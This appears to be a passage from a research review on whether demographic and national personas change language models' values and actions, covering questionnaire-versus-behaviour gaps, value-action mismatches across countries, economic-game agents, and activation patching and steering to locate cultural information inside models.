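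It is hard to tell which value a reply expresses. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write replies that expressed a particular value, only about 11% did so. They therefore had it write varied replies, asked 681 people how similar each one was to their own thoughts, and gave the same people the 21-item questionnaire. A reply counts as expressing tradition if people who cared more about tradition tended to rate it as more similar to their own thoughts, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

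Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to produce each of these prepared replies. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The score for a value c is

score(c) = (1 / |S_c|) × Σ_s [ (1 / |R_c,s|) × Σ_r log P(r | s) ]

where S_c is the set of requests with at least one reply that expresses c, R_c,s is the set of such replies to request s, and log P(r | s) is the log-probability of reply r. In words, the score averages the replies within each request and then averages the requests, so that a request with several relevant replies counts no more than a request with one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request has two replies expressing tradition, at −150 and −170, and another has one, at −190. The first request averages −160, so the score for tradition is (−160 − 190)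 / 2 = −175. Scores closer to zero mean more likely replies.

Even without personas, a model's ranking of the ten values differed between questionnaires and everyday replies. The rankings from the two questionnaires were similar, with an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking from everyday replies correlated at only 0.31 with the longer questionnaire and 0.28 with the shorter one.

### What the personas changed

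Song and colleagues gave seven models eight personas, using system prompts such as "You are a male. Please think, behave, and talk accordingly." They left out the smallest Gemma model because it often failed to answer as a persona. The human data came from 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel and includes Schwartz's 21 items.

For each group of people, the human shift is the group's average priorities minus those of the whole sample. For each persona, the model's shift is its scores with the persona minus its scores without one. Song and colleagues first subtracted the mean of the ten values from each set of scores, so that only relative priorities counted. Each shift is then a list of ten numbers, and cosine similarity compares the two lists:

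cosine = Σ (h_v × m_v) / (√Σ h_v² × √Σ m_v²)

Here h_v and m_v are the human and model shifts on value v. The result is 1 if the two shifts have the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It does not depend on the size of the shifts, so a model that shifts ten times as far as people do can still score 1.

| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | 21-item questionnaire | Everyday replies |
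|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

Simply counting how often a model's shift goes in the same direction as the human shift gives the same result. Eight personas and ten values make 80 comparisons. The directions matched in 62 of them with the longer questionnaire, 55 with the shorter one, and 40 with everyday replies, which is the average expected by chance.

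Cosine similarity makes the questionnaire results look better than they are because it hides how much the personas exaggerate differences. In the survey, left-wing and right-wing respondents differ by 0.29 points on universalism, or concern for all people and nature. On the longer questionnaire, the left-wing and right-wing personas differed by 3.50 points on a six-point scale. The direction of the difference was right, but its size was greatly exaggerated.

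The personas did affect everyday replies, so a lack of effect there does not explain the mean of −0.03. Relative to the spread among a model's ten values, the average shift was 0.37 in the replies and about 0.7 on the questionnaires, compared with 0.20 among people.

### Do the questionnaires give the answer away?

Song and colleagues propose that questionnaire items reveal what they measure. For example, an item about someone who finds religious belief important is obviously about tradition, so a model told that it is 80 can draw on the common belief that old people are traditional. By contrast, in one of the everyday requests, a user asks whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, without naming any value or trait.

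To test this, they gave seven models each item together with the definition of a value or personality trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true matches that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. The models averaged 0.69 and 0.72 on Schwartz's two questionnaires, 0.83 and 0.80 on two personality questionnaires, and 0.09 on the everyday items. Answering "yes" every time would score about 0.12 on the everyday items, so the models showed almost no ability to recognize what those items measured.

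Song and colleagues also rewrote 84 questionnaire items to hide which trait or value each one measures. For instance, they replaced a description of someone who thinks people should do as they are told with one of someone who waits at a red light at an empty intersection at 3 a.m. If models answer consistently because they recognize what an item measures, their answers to the rewritten items should be less consistent. On the longer personality questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49% of the variation in answers before the rewrite and 24% after, with a drop in all eight models. On the 40 value items, the share explained by the intended value fell from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five of the eight. Random labels would explain about 9% and 23%, respectively.

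The evidence is thus weaker for values than for personality, but the personas were tested on values. This may be partly because the rewriting did not hide the values very well, since recognition fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. People might also answer such specific descriptions less consistently, so it is unclear how much of the drop is peculiar to models. The most useful test would give the rewritten value items to models with personas. If the proposed cause is right, the match with human groups should shrink as the cues become harder to recognize.

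Post-training may strengthen the habit. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after post-training. On the original value items, the intended value explained an average of 42% of the variation before and 61% after, while on the rewritten items the figure stayed at 45%. Four models are a small sample, but the results are consistent with models learning to give an appropriate answer when the topic of a question is recognizable.

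The persona experiment changed two things at once. Its everyday items hide the value, and they ask the model to produce a reply instead of rating a description. An earlier experiment in *Value Portrait* changed only the items. GPT-4o, answering as various demographic personas, rated how similar the everyday replies were to its own thoughts. Its ratings matched the European Social Survey poorly. The male persona scored 0.58 points higher on tradition than the female persona, whereas women in the survey scored 0.11 points higher than men. The left and right personas differed by 0.74 points on hedonism, compared with 0.03 for people in the survey. The mismatch appeared even though the model was still giving ratings, which supports the view that obvious items account for much of the success on questionnaires. The comparison is loose, however, because Song and colleagues did not test GPT-4o.

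### One shift for every persona

In replies to everyday requests, the male persona scored −0.59 and the female persona 0.62, while the right-wing persona scored −0.69 and the left-wing persona 0.65. Song and colleagues call these opposite signs "directional incoherence", which suggests that the male and female personas pushed the replies in different directions.

The shifts listed in the paper's appendix suggest the reverse. All eight personas made replies expressing benevolence, universalism and self-direction relatively more likely, and replies expressing achievement, power, stimulation and tradition relatively less likely. The cosine similarity between paired personas' shifts is about 0.92 for male and female, 0.93 for right and left, 0.89 for the two levels of education, and 0.86 for ages 20 to 39 and 80 or over. The persona aged 80 or over raised the models' ratings of tradition by 1.46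 points on the longer questionnaire but made replies expressing tradition relatively less likely.

The opposite signs for men and women would appear even if a model shifted the same way for every persona. Men and women together make up the whole survey sample, so if men care more than average about stimulation, women must care less than average. The human shifts for men and women are therefore almost exact opposites. In an invented case with two values, the human shift is +0.1 on stimulation and −0.1 on security for men, and the reverse for women. If every persona moves a model by −1 on stimulation and +1 on security, the model scores −1 as a man and +1 as a woman, although its shift is identical for both.

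The same arithmetic makes the averages uninformative. When both members of an opposed pair shift the same way, their scores cancel, and their matches in direction add up to about 10 out of 20 whatever the shift. The observed totals for the four pairs are 10, 9, 11 and 10. A mean of −0.03 therefore does not show that the personas changed the replies at random.

Song and colleagues do not draw this inference. It also rests on averages over seven models, and at least six of them moved in the same direction in only 14 of the 80 comparisons. A few models with large shifts could therefore be responsible for much of the common pattern.

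If the shared shift is real, it may come from giving the model any persona at all. The human shifts are measured from the average person, but the models' shifts are measured from an assistant with no persona, so telling the assistant that it is a man also tells it to answer as a person. The questionnaire results also hint at this, since the male and female personas both raised hedonism and stimulation. A fairer baseline would be a persona from no particular group, such as the "average human being" in Tao and colleagues' default prompts.

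The shared shift could also come from the length of the replies and have nothing to do with values. A long reply has a lower total probability than a short one, and if a persona makes every word slightly less likely, the long reply loses more. Consistent with this, the values whose replies were most probable before the persona was added tended to gain the most from it, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the ten values. Length also affected the scores without personas. When Song and colleagues repeated that comparison using the average per token instead of the total, the correlation with the longer questionnaire fell from 0.31 to −0.04.

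The shift that opposite personas share could still hide a real carry-over of their values into everyday replies. Subtracting one persona's shift from that of its opposite removes what they share, and the remainder can be compared with the difference between the two human groups. On the longer questionnaire the match is good, ranging from 0.48 for education to 0.95 for age. In everyday replies it is roughly zero for gender, age and education, and about −0.6 for politics. The figures for replies are rough because the appendix lists those shifts scaled to a common length, but they give no evidence that the personas' values reached the replies once the shared part is removed.

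### How well do prepared replies measure enacted values?

The main doubt about the experiment is whether the probability of a prepared reply reflects values at all. That probability depends mostly on wording, topic and length. The value a reply expressed explained only about 4% of the variation in the models' scores for everyday replies, no more than random labels would explain. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the consistency seen in questionnaires does not come from stable dispositions. The result could equally mean that the measurement is too noisy to detect them.

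The replies do carry some information about values. Human ratings of the same replies show a pattern by value, which explained 8.4% of the variation in a separate check, compared with the 2.3% expected if there were no pattern. But the raters were judging replies that somebody else had written, while the models' scores concern producing them, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not equivalent. A stronger check would be to tell a model to put tradition first and see whether replies expressing tradition become more likely. If they did not, the failure of the demographic personas would mean little.

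The prepared replies also suit some models better than others. Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies of its own to every request, then ranked these and the five prepared replies by probability. The best prepared reply had a median rank of 1 out of 15 for four of the models, but 11 for both Gemma models. It usually ranked below all ten of Gemma's own replies, so Gemma would rarely write anything like the prepared ones. The requests are also worded unusually. For the personal dilemmas, the prompt asked the model to react as if it were in the situation, whereas a chatbot would normally advise the person who is.

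In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) avoided prepared replies and still found little carry-over from questionnaires to behaviour. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, personas described as agreeable or as self-controlled. They then measured how well a model's scores predicted whether it had the persona, where a coefficient of zero means that the score has no predictive value. Self-reported agreeableness predicted the agreeable persona, with coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 depending on how the prompt described it. How often a model gave in when shown a user who disagreed with its answer to a moral dilemma predicted the persona poorly (−0.05 to 0.32). Self-reports also predicted the self-controlled persona (2.2 to 2.9), but risk-taking in a card game did not (−0.14 to 0.20).

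The two tasks may not measure the same thing. An agreeable person might be kind to a user without changing their position on a moral question. Song and colleagues measured the same ten values in both tasks, but they used prepared replies and only open models. *The Personality Illusion* used the models' own responses, including some from commercial models, but linked them to the personas less directly. Because the two experiments have different faults, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

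Neither experiment named a country. The human data in the persona comparison are almost entirely European, and the people who linked replies to values all took part in English. Many demographic groups also barely differ in their values, so their differences are hard to reproduce. Men and women in the European Social Survey were within 0.1 points of the overall average on every value. Age is a fairer test, since people aged 80 or over scored 0.53 points above the average on conformity and 0.52 below it on stimulation. The everyday replies failed that test too, with scores of −0.26 and 0.05. A national persona might do better if models associate a country with particular ways of handling a quarrel or a favor. Its effect might also appear in choices between actions rather than in the wording of replies. But an operator who has checked a persona only with a questionnaire has little reason to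 expect the same values in the chatbot's replies.

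## Stated values and chosen actions across countries

Psychologists call it a value-action gap when people say they care about something, such as the environment, but act otherwise. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for this gap in language models told to answer as people from 12 countries. Their test is closer to cultural prompting than Song and colleagues' test, because Song's personas named no country. It also has models choose between actions.

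### One value, two tasks

Shen and colleagues tested 56 values from Schwartz's theory in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health, work and religion. The countries are the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Australia, India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Nigeria, Egypt and Uganda. For each value in each setting, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

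One of the values is social power, defined as "control over others, dominance". An example in health care is deciding which provider the family visits and making sure that everyone complies. In the first task, GPT-4o-mini had to imagine being from Nigeria and state how far it agreed with this value in the context of health. It disagreed. In a separate second task with the same country and topic, it had to choose between two actions, and it chose the one that expressed social power, contradicting its stated position.

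Each task used eight wordings. Shen and colleagues averaged the answers and put them on a scale from 0 (agree) to 1 (disagree). The alignment distance for a value is |v − a|, where v is the stated stance and a is the chosen action. For the alignment rate, they first rounded every answer to "agree" or "disagree" and then computed an F1 score, which here amounts to

alignment rate = 2b / (2b + m)

where b is the number of pairs in which the model rejects the value both times and m is the number of mismatches. Pairs in which it accepts the value both times do not count. Rounding can also exaggerate a gap. In an invented case, a stance of 0.55 and an action of 0.45 are a full mismatch, although the distance is only 0.10.

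### What the rates hide

GPT-4o-mini had the highest overall alignment rate, 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo the lowest, 0.179. The table averages the published country rates over the six Western countries and the six African and Asian ones. It includes the seven models in the paper's results table, although the paper's text sometimes gives the number as six.

| Model | Rate, Western | Rate, African and Asian | Mismatched pairs | Accepted value, chose against it | Rejected value, chose for it |
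|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.52 | 15.5% | 415 | 729 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 16.3% | 789 | 413 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.46 | 14.2% | 626 | 427 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 802 | 284 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 16.1% | 497 | 695 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 15.0% | 903 | 203 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.19 | 0.17 | 19.2% | 36 | 1,385 |

GPT-4o-mini's stated stance predicted its choice fairly well. The two matched in 84.5% of the 7,392 pairs, compared with about 71% if they had been unrelated. Its rate is only 0.564 because the formula ignores pairs in which the model accepted the value both times, and models accept most values. The rate implies that GPT-4o-mini rejected the value both times in about 740 pairs.

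GPT-3.5-turbo's stated values and chosen actions mismatched in 19% of pairs, barely less than the roughly 22% expected if the two were unrelated. It rejected about a fifth of the values when asked directly, but chose the action expressing the value about 97% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse in its mismatches, endorsing values and then choosing actions against them.

The lower rates in African and Asian settings are clearest for Llama, Claude and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. The lower rates do not necessarily mean that those personas were less consistent. Suppose a model has 20 mismatches in each of two countries. If it rejects 20 values both times in one country but only 10 both times in the other, its rates are 40/60, or 0.67, and 20/40, or 0.50. The country rates alone therefore cannot distinguish a difference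 in how many values the personas reject from a difference in consistency.

The machine-written actions are another source of error. Shen and colleagues had 27 people check 90 of them, and majorities judged about 88% to reflect the intended stance. Errors in the remaining 12% could account for much of a 15% mismatch. The checkers came from nine of the countries, and nobody from Nigeria, Pakistan or Uganda checked the actions written for those countries.

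Some actions are also so extreme that a model can reject them without contradicting its stated values. In one American example, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticize fellow members of a religious group when it disagreed with them. The alternative was to give them "unwavering support" in every instance, which a loyal person might also refuse to do.

The main limitation for judging cultural prompts is that every prompt named a country. The rate compares a model's answers only with each other, so a model that ignored the word "Nigeria" in both tasks could score perfectly. Measuring carry-over would require running the same two tasks without a country, to see how much naming Nigeria shifts the stated stance and how much it shifts the choice. The study also has no data on what Nigerians would choose. All seven models are now old, so their individual scores are a poor guide to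 current ones.

### How consistent are people?

People would also fall short of this standard. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same pair of tests. The researchers turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into 15,000 questions with four possible actions, each meant to express a different one of Schwartz's ten values. In one question, a separated mother learns that her son's father will take the boy to his new partner's house without consulting her. Her options include insisting on being consulted about all such plans and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed.

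Ten models and 55 Americans answered questions of this kind and also completed Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. Eight of the Americans failed the attention checks, leaving 47. The correlation between the values stated in the questionnaire and those reflected in the chosen actions was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. On this measure, models are only slightly less consistent than people.

These correlations are very imprecise because each uses averages for only ten values. Treating the values as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.30 to 0.83 for the human figure, so people could be much more consistent than models, or less consistent. The human figure also describes groups, so it does not show how well one person's questionnaire predicts that person's choices. When participants saw a scenario again with its options in a different order, they chose the same action only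 69.4% of the time.

The options may have influenced the choices more than the stated values did. The models' average choices across the ten values correlated at 0.99 or more with each other and at 0.99 with the human average. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote the options. If the actions for some values were better advice, people and models would both prefer them, whatever they had said in the questionnaire. That would lower both correlations between stated values and chosen actions, even if no person or model acted against a stated value.

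A persona's depth should therefore be judged by whether its actions match its stated values as consistently as those of people from the country do on the same tasks, which is fairer than requiring a perfect match. None of these experiments measured how consistent people are on those tasks.

### Self-descriptions without a persona

Questionnaires written for people might predict a model's behavior poorly only because their questions cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

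Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Their ratings correlated at 0.51 on average with ratings by other language models, so the traits were visible in the replies. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though even that estimate is uncertain with 25 models. For guardedness it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

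So borrowed human concepts don't fully explain the problem. The questionnaire format may still contribute, since items that asked directly about a tendency ranked the models quite differently from items that described a scenario.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap between how models describe themselves and what they advise. They turned questionnaire statements into dilemmas, such as whether to book a bargain trip before checking one's savings, and had 25 models answer in their own words. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The comparison used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so recommending the impulsive action slightly more than half the time would not be unusually impulsive. The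 rankings are better evidence of a gap, because a model that described itself as more impulsive than others often did not give more impulsive advice.

Self-reported traits may predict conduct better in larger models. Han and colleagues tested whether these traits predicted a model's conduct in the same direction as they do in people. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Small Llama and Qwen models scored 43% to 50%, GPT-4o scored 68% and Qwen3-235B scored 82%, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly better than guessing.

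All these comparisons are between models under neutral prompts. Even if a questionnaire can't rank models by how they act, it could still detect how a persona changes one model, so the effect of personas needs to be tested separately.

### When a persona reaches the choice

Han and colleagues found that personas changed models' self-reports far more reliably than their behaviour, and later work found a similar pattern. *ActTraitBench* (May 2026) reports that in 12 of 14 models, a persona prompt brought self-reports closer to the intended personality than it brought decisions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), self-reports and behaviour from separate sessions remained linked in only two of 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. Personas weakened the link in those two models and did not restore it in any of the others.

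Prompts can also change chosen actions more than stated values. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), personas lowered honesty and humility by 1.85 standardized units in workplace-style dilemmas but by only 0.47 in a questionnaire, so the questionnaire alone would have understated the effect on conduct.

In the second experiment by Huang and colleagues, a persona strongly influenced the models' choices, although the researchers present this as a failure they call "role-play resistance". They gave four models a value and asked which of four actions best reflected it. The models chose correctly 88.7% of the time, but did worse when told to be a person who deeply holds the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for achievement.

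The drop was small, at most 3.9 points on average for any model, so all four still chose the intended action about 85% of the time or more, compared with 25% for guessing. Huang and colleagues also report drops of up to 10% on questions a model had first answered correctly, but that figure is inflated. The model could only do as well or worse on those questions the second time, so some drop would appear even if the persona had no effect.

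These personas had an easy task, because the prompt named the value, defined it and gave examples of people who hold it. A model told only that it is from Nigeria has to work out which values matter there and how they apply to the decision. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that the persona effects that persist when a task's story changes come from descriptions whose words correspond to actions. That would explain why "you value achievement" affects a choice more reliably than a demographic label, and it suggests that operators should describe the behavior they want as well as the country.

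### Cultural agents in economic games

If detail matters, a long description of a society should work better than its name. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) built such descriptions of six small societies from web pages, including Wikipedia and National Geographic articles. GPT-3.5 then played economic games as a representative member of each society. The researchers report in the abstract that the agents behaved qualitatively like real people where data exist.

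In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum, in this case a day's wage, and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. González Bonorino and colleagues asked the agents about each split from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, 100 times per society. The agents' answers differed significantly between societies in both games, so the profiles affected choices as well as self-descriptions.

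The match with real people is much weaker. The table compares the agents' results in the ultimatum game with field results that González Bonorino and colleagues collected from earlier studies. The human rejection rates cover all offers, while the agents' rates cover offers of 10% to 30%.

| Society | Most common offer, people | Offer agents agreed to most often | Rejections, people | Rejections of low offers, agents |
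|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 30% | 60% | 24% | 77% |
| Orma (Kenya) | 30% | 60% | 4% | 72% |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 50% | 60% | 0% | 73% |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 25% | 60% and 70% | 0% | 68% |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 15% | 60% | 4.8% | 54% |

Among the people studied, the Hadza rejected the most offers, and the Hadza agent rejected the most among the agents. This match is the strongest evidence for the method, but among these five societies, the Hadza agent's rejections differed significantly only from the Machiguenga agent's. The Aché agent refused nearly three-quarters of low offers, whereas the Aché studied in the field refused none. Machiguenga people made the lowest offers, yet their agent was the most willing to offer 60%.

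The agents did worse in the dictator game. Orma and Tsimané people most often gave away half, and Hadza people most often gave between nothing and a tenth. Of the three corresponding agents, the Tsimané agent agreed to give nothing most often (21 times in 100) and the Hadza agent least often (7 times). No agent agreed to an equal split more than four times in 100. The agents rejected nearly every proposed division, so the game hardly measured their generosity. The prompt may have caused this, since it described a proposal to give "at most" a certain amount.

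In the ultimatum game, an agent with a Hadza profile refused an offer of 60% of the money, explaining that taking more than the proposer would violate egalitarian values. Real Hadza have a strong ethic of sharing, but they still made low offers in the dictator game. An agent built from descriptions of a society's ideals may follow them more literally than the society's members do, and so fail to reproduce the gap between people's values and actions.

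Other game experiments produced more humanlike results but left the effect of culture unclear. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), agents with profiles drawn from the World Values Survey offered 41% on average, within the 40% to 50% range common in human experiments. Because this figure averages all the profiles, it cannot show whether agents from different countries bargain differently. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) gave agents profiles containing 21 behavioural measurements, which brought their results closer to those of humans, mainly when they responded to offers. These profiles describe how people make economic decisions, so they guide the agents far more directly than a nationality does.

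### Culture or memory of the experiments?

Researchers have published results from these games for decades, and a model may have learned those results in pretraining. An agent that offers 41% could be bargaining as its profile suggests or repeating the usual result. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) states the general objection in its title.

Simple recall does not explain the results for the small societies well. The Machiguenga are known in this literature for their low offers, so an agent reproducing the published findings would not have favoured 60%. But such errors are also evidence against the claim that the agents resemble the people. Where an agent does match, as with the Hadza rejections, memorised findings could explain it.

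González Bonorino and colleagues knew of no published results in these games for the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil, so the model should have had none to recall. The Yanomami agent rejected 91% of low offers, more than any other agent, but without human data nobody can say whether Yanomami people would do the same. To test such predictions properly, the researchers propose building a profile of an unstudied group, recording the agent's choices and only then running the experiment in the field.

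## Where a named country acts inside the model

Researchers cannot tell from outputs alone whether a cultural profile changed how an agent weighs fairness or only led it to recall a published result. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record its activations, alter them and see whether the answer changes.

Veselovsky and colleagues used this approach to find where a country's name takes effect. They started with a failure in GPT-4o. When asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, the model answered "orange", as an American would. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual color there, so it could produce the fact, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it.

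The test for this gap used nearly 12,000 questions with two options, such as whether the user is more likely to live in Chicago or Istanbul. The implicit cue was the language of the question, and the explicit cue was a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" before the English version. The explicit cue usually produced at least 10 percentage points more local answers than the implicit cue. The difference reached 68 points for Bengali in Aya, a model built to be multilingual. It was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. Putting a single local word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question closed most of the gap.

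Some of this is ordinary inference. A model can reasonably guess Istanbul after reading "I live in Turkey" without having a Turkish outlook.

### Copying activations from one prompt to another

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the token's activation:

new activation = old activation + the layer's contribution

Each layer's contribution to a token's activation depends on that token and all the earlier ones. After the final layer, the last token's activation determines which token comes next.

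Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and watching the answer. Veselovsky and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, in four steps:

1. Run a source prompt, for example a Turkish question that opens with "I live in Turkey" and has options labelled A and B. Save the last token's activation after one layer.
2. Run a target prompt, which is the same question without that sentence and with options labelled 1 and 2.
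3. At the same layer, overwrite the last token's activation with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Record the probability of each answer, then repeat for the other layers.

Because the two prompts label their options differently, the model's answer shows what the copied activation contained. Suppose the American and Turkish names are labeled A and B in the source prompt and 1 and 2 in the target prompt, and that the model answers "1" to the target prompt without the patch. If it answers "B" after the patch, the activation held a finished answer from the source run. If it answers "2", the activation held something about Turkey, which the later layers then applied to the options in the target prompt.

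Patching the early layers had little effect, because later layers read the target prompt again and overwrote the copied activations. Patching the last layers nearly always made the model output the answer letter from the source prompt. Patching the layers in between made the model much more likely to choose the local answer, using the target prompt's own labels. This effect rose at about layer 23 and faded by layer 30. When the two prompts differed only in language, the effect appeared in the same layers but was weaker.

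Veselovsky and colleagues take the shared location as a sign that both cues work through the same mechanism. But the cues affect survey answers differently, which suggests that they can carry different content even when they act in the same layers.

### A direction for each country

Activation steering goes a step further, by adding a fixed direction to the activations instead of copying them from another run. To find the direction for Turkey, the researchers averaged the last token's activation over many questions with "I live in Turkey" and subtracted the average over the same questions without it:

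v = mean(with the country) − mean(without it)

They then added this steering vector while the model answered questions that named no country:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. A negative α made the answers more American.

On two-option questions in the local language, the vector raised the share of answers that fit Turkey from 56.0% to 70.1%, compared with 91.3% when the prompt named the country. Since the other option was always American, the vector might only have steered the model away from American answers. A version with five options, each from a different country, rules this out. The last column shows how far the vector closed the gap between results with the language cue and results with the country named.

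| Country | Language only | Vector added | Country named | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 71.9% | 86.3% | 68% |
| United States | 21.9% | 59.6% | 84.8% | 60% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 52.6% | 84.1% | 43% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 54.2% | 91.4% | 41% |
| France | 23.3% | 30.8% | 86.0% | 12% |

Guessing would give 20%, so the vectors carry information about particular countries, although the French one carries little. These figures use the best layer and strength for each country, so they probably overstate how well the method works. Vectors built from a difference in language were weaker. On two-option questions, they raised the share of local answers by about 8 points on average, compared with 16 for vectors built from a named country.

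A vector computed only from questions about people's names also worked on questions about cities, where it raised the share of local answers from 42.6% to 66.7%. On CulturalBench, a test that includes questions about customs such as how people celebrate a festival, the same vector raised the score only from 75.2% to 76.9%, while naming the country gave 86.0%. The vector seems to encode more about where people live than about how they behave.

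Steering is also geographically imprecise. With the Turkish vector, a request for a traditional dance produced the dabke, which is Levantine, and one for a local recipe produced a Syrian dip. The Russian vector produced Ukrainian borscht, and the Bangladeshi vector produced a classical dance from southern India. These are single examples, but the mismatch is similar to that of the Arab persona, whose survey answers matched Iran and Turkey better than Egypt. But steering produced more varied stories than naming the country did, and GPT-4o judged them less stereotyped in four of five languages.

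### Separating culture from language

A steering vector changes thousands of numbers at once. Other researchers have looked for individual neurons, the units inside each layer, that respond to one culture. But a neuron that is active on Persian proverbs may be responding to the Persian language rather than to Iranian culture.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by subtraction. They first ran four open models on Wikipedia text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, and counted how often each neuron was active in each language. After scaling the six rates so that they add up to 1, they computed the entropy:

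entropy = −Σ p log p

A neuron equally active in all six languages scores log 6, or about 1.79, and one active only in Danish scores 0. The 1% of neurons with the lowest scores counted as language neurons. To find culture neurons, the researchers repeated the procedure with texts chosen for their cultural content, such as proverbs, etiquette rules, stories and survey statements. Removing the Persian language neurons from the Persian culture neurons left the "pure" culture neurons.

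On average, 56.7% of culture neurons were pure. Setting a culture's pure neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting that culture's texts and had little effect on its predictions of other cultures' texts. This did about 76% as much damage as zeroing all the culture neurons.

Namazifard and Galke conclude that models store much of their cultural information apart from language. But the 43% overlap between culture and language neurons is also evidence that the two are entangled, since unrelated sets would share only about 1%. Subtracting the language neurons may not remove everything linguistic. The German cultural texts include statements in German, so a neuron that responds to proverbs or dialect but not to encyclopedia prose would be counted as a culture neuron.

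Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how much each neuron contributed to correct answers instead of how often it was active. Their score estimates how far the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were off, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the probability changes with that activation. They discarded neurons that only help with the question format or pass along a country's name. They identified the neurons that pass along names using reading questions, such as which of two countries a man went to for an internship.

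Fewer than 1% of neurons remained, mostly in the early and middle layers. Switching them off cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on everyday cultural knowledge from 66.0% to 35.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Doing so had less effect on predictions of national answers to the World Values Survey, which became significantly worse in three of six models and slightly better in two. The neurons that hold facts about a culture may therefore matter less for predicting its values.

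The most influential of these neurons in Gemma 3 contributed to the right answer on only 29% of the questions, which suggests that it encodes a particular piece of knowledge rather than controlling culture in general. Yamamoto and colleagues also failed to reproduce Namazifard and Galke's finding that culture neurons are mainly in the upper layers. The neurons that the earlier method picked out had almost no effect on answers to cultural questions. Yamamoto's team suspects that such neurons respond to typical wordings, which would matter for predicting text but not for choosing an answer. Researchers therefore do not agree on where culture is located in these models, perhaps partly because their methods detect different stages of processing, from reading the country's name to writing the reply.

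### The default inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, so they are easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries and regions through open models and kept the features that best indicated which country or region a statement described. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature for olives and olive oil is common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and one for tea responds to statements about 18 of the 22 countries and regions. They averaged the features over each country's statements to get its profile, then subtracted the average profile of the others to get a steering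 direction.

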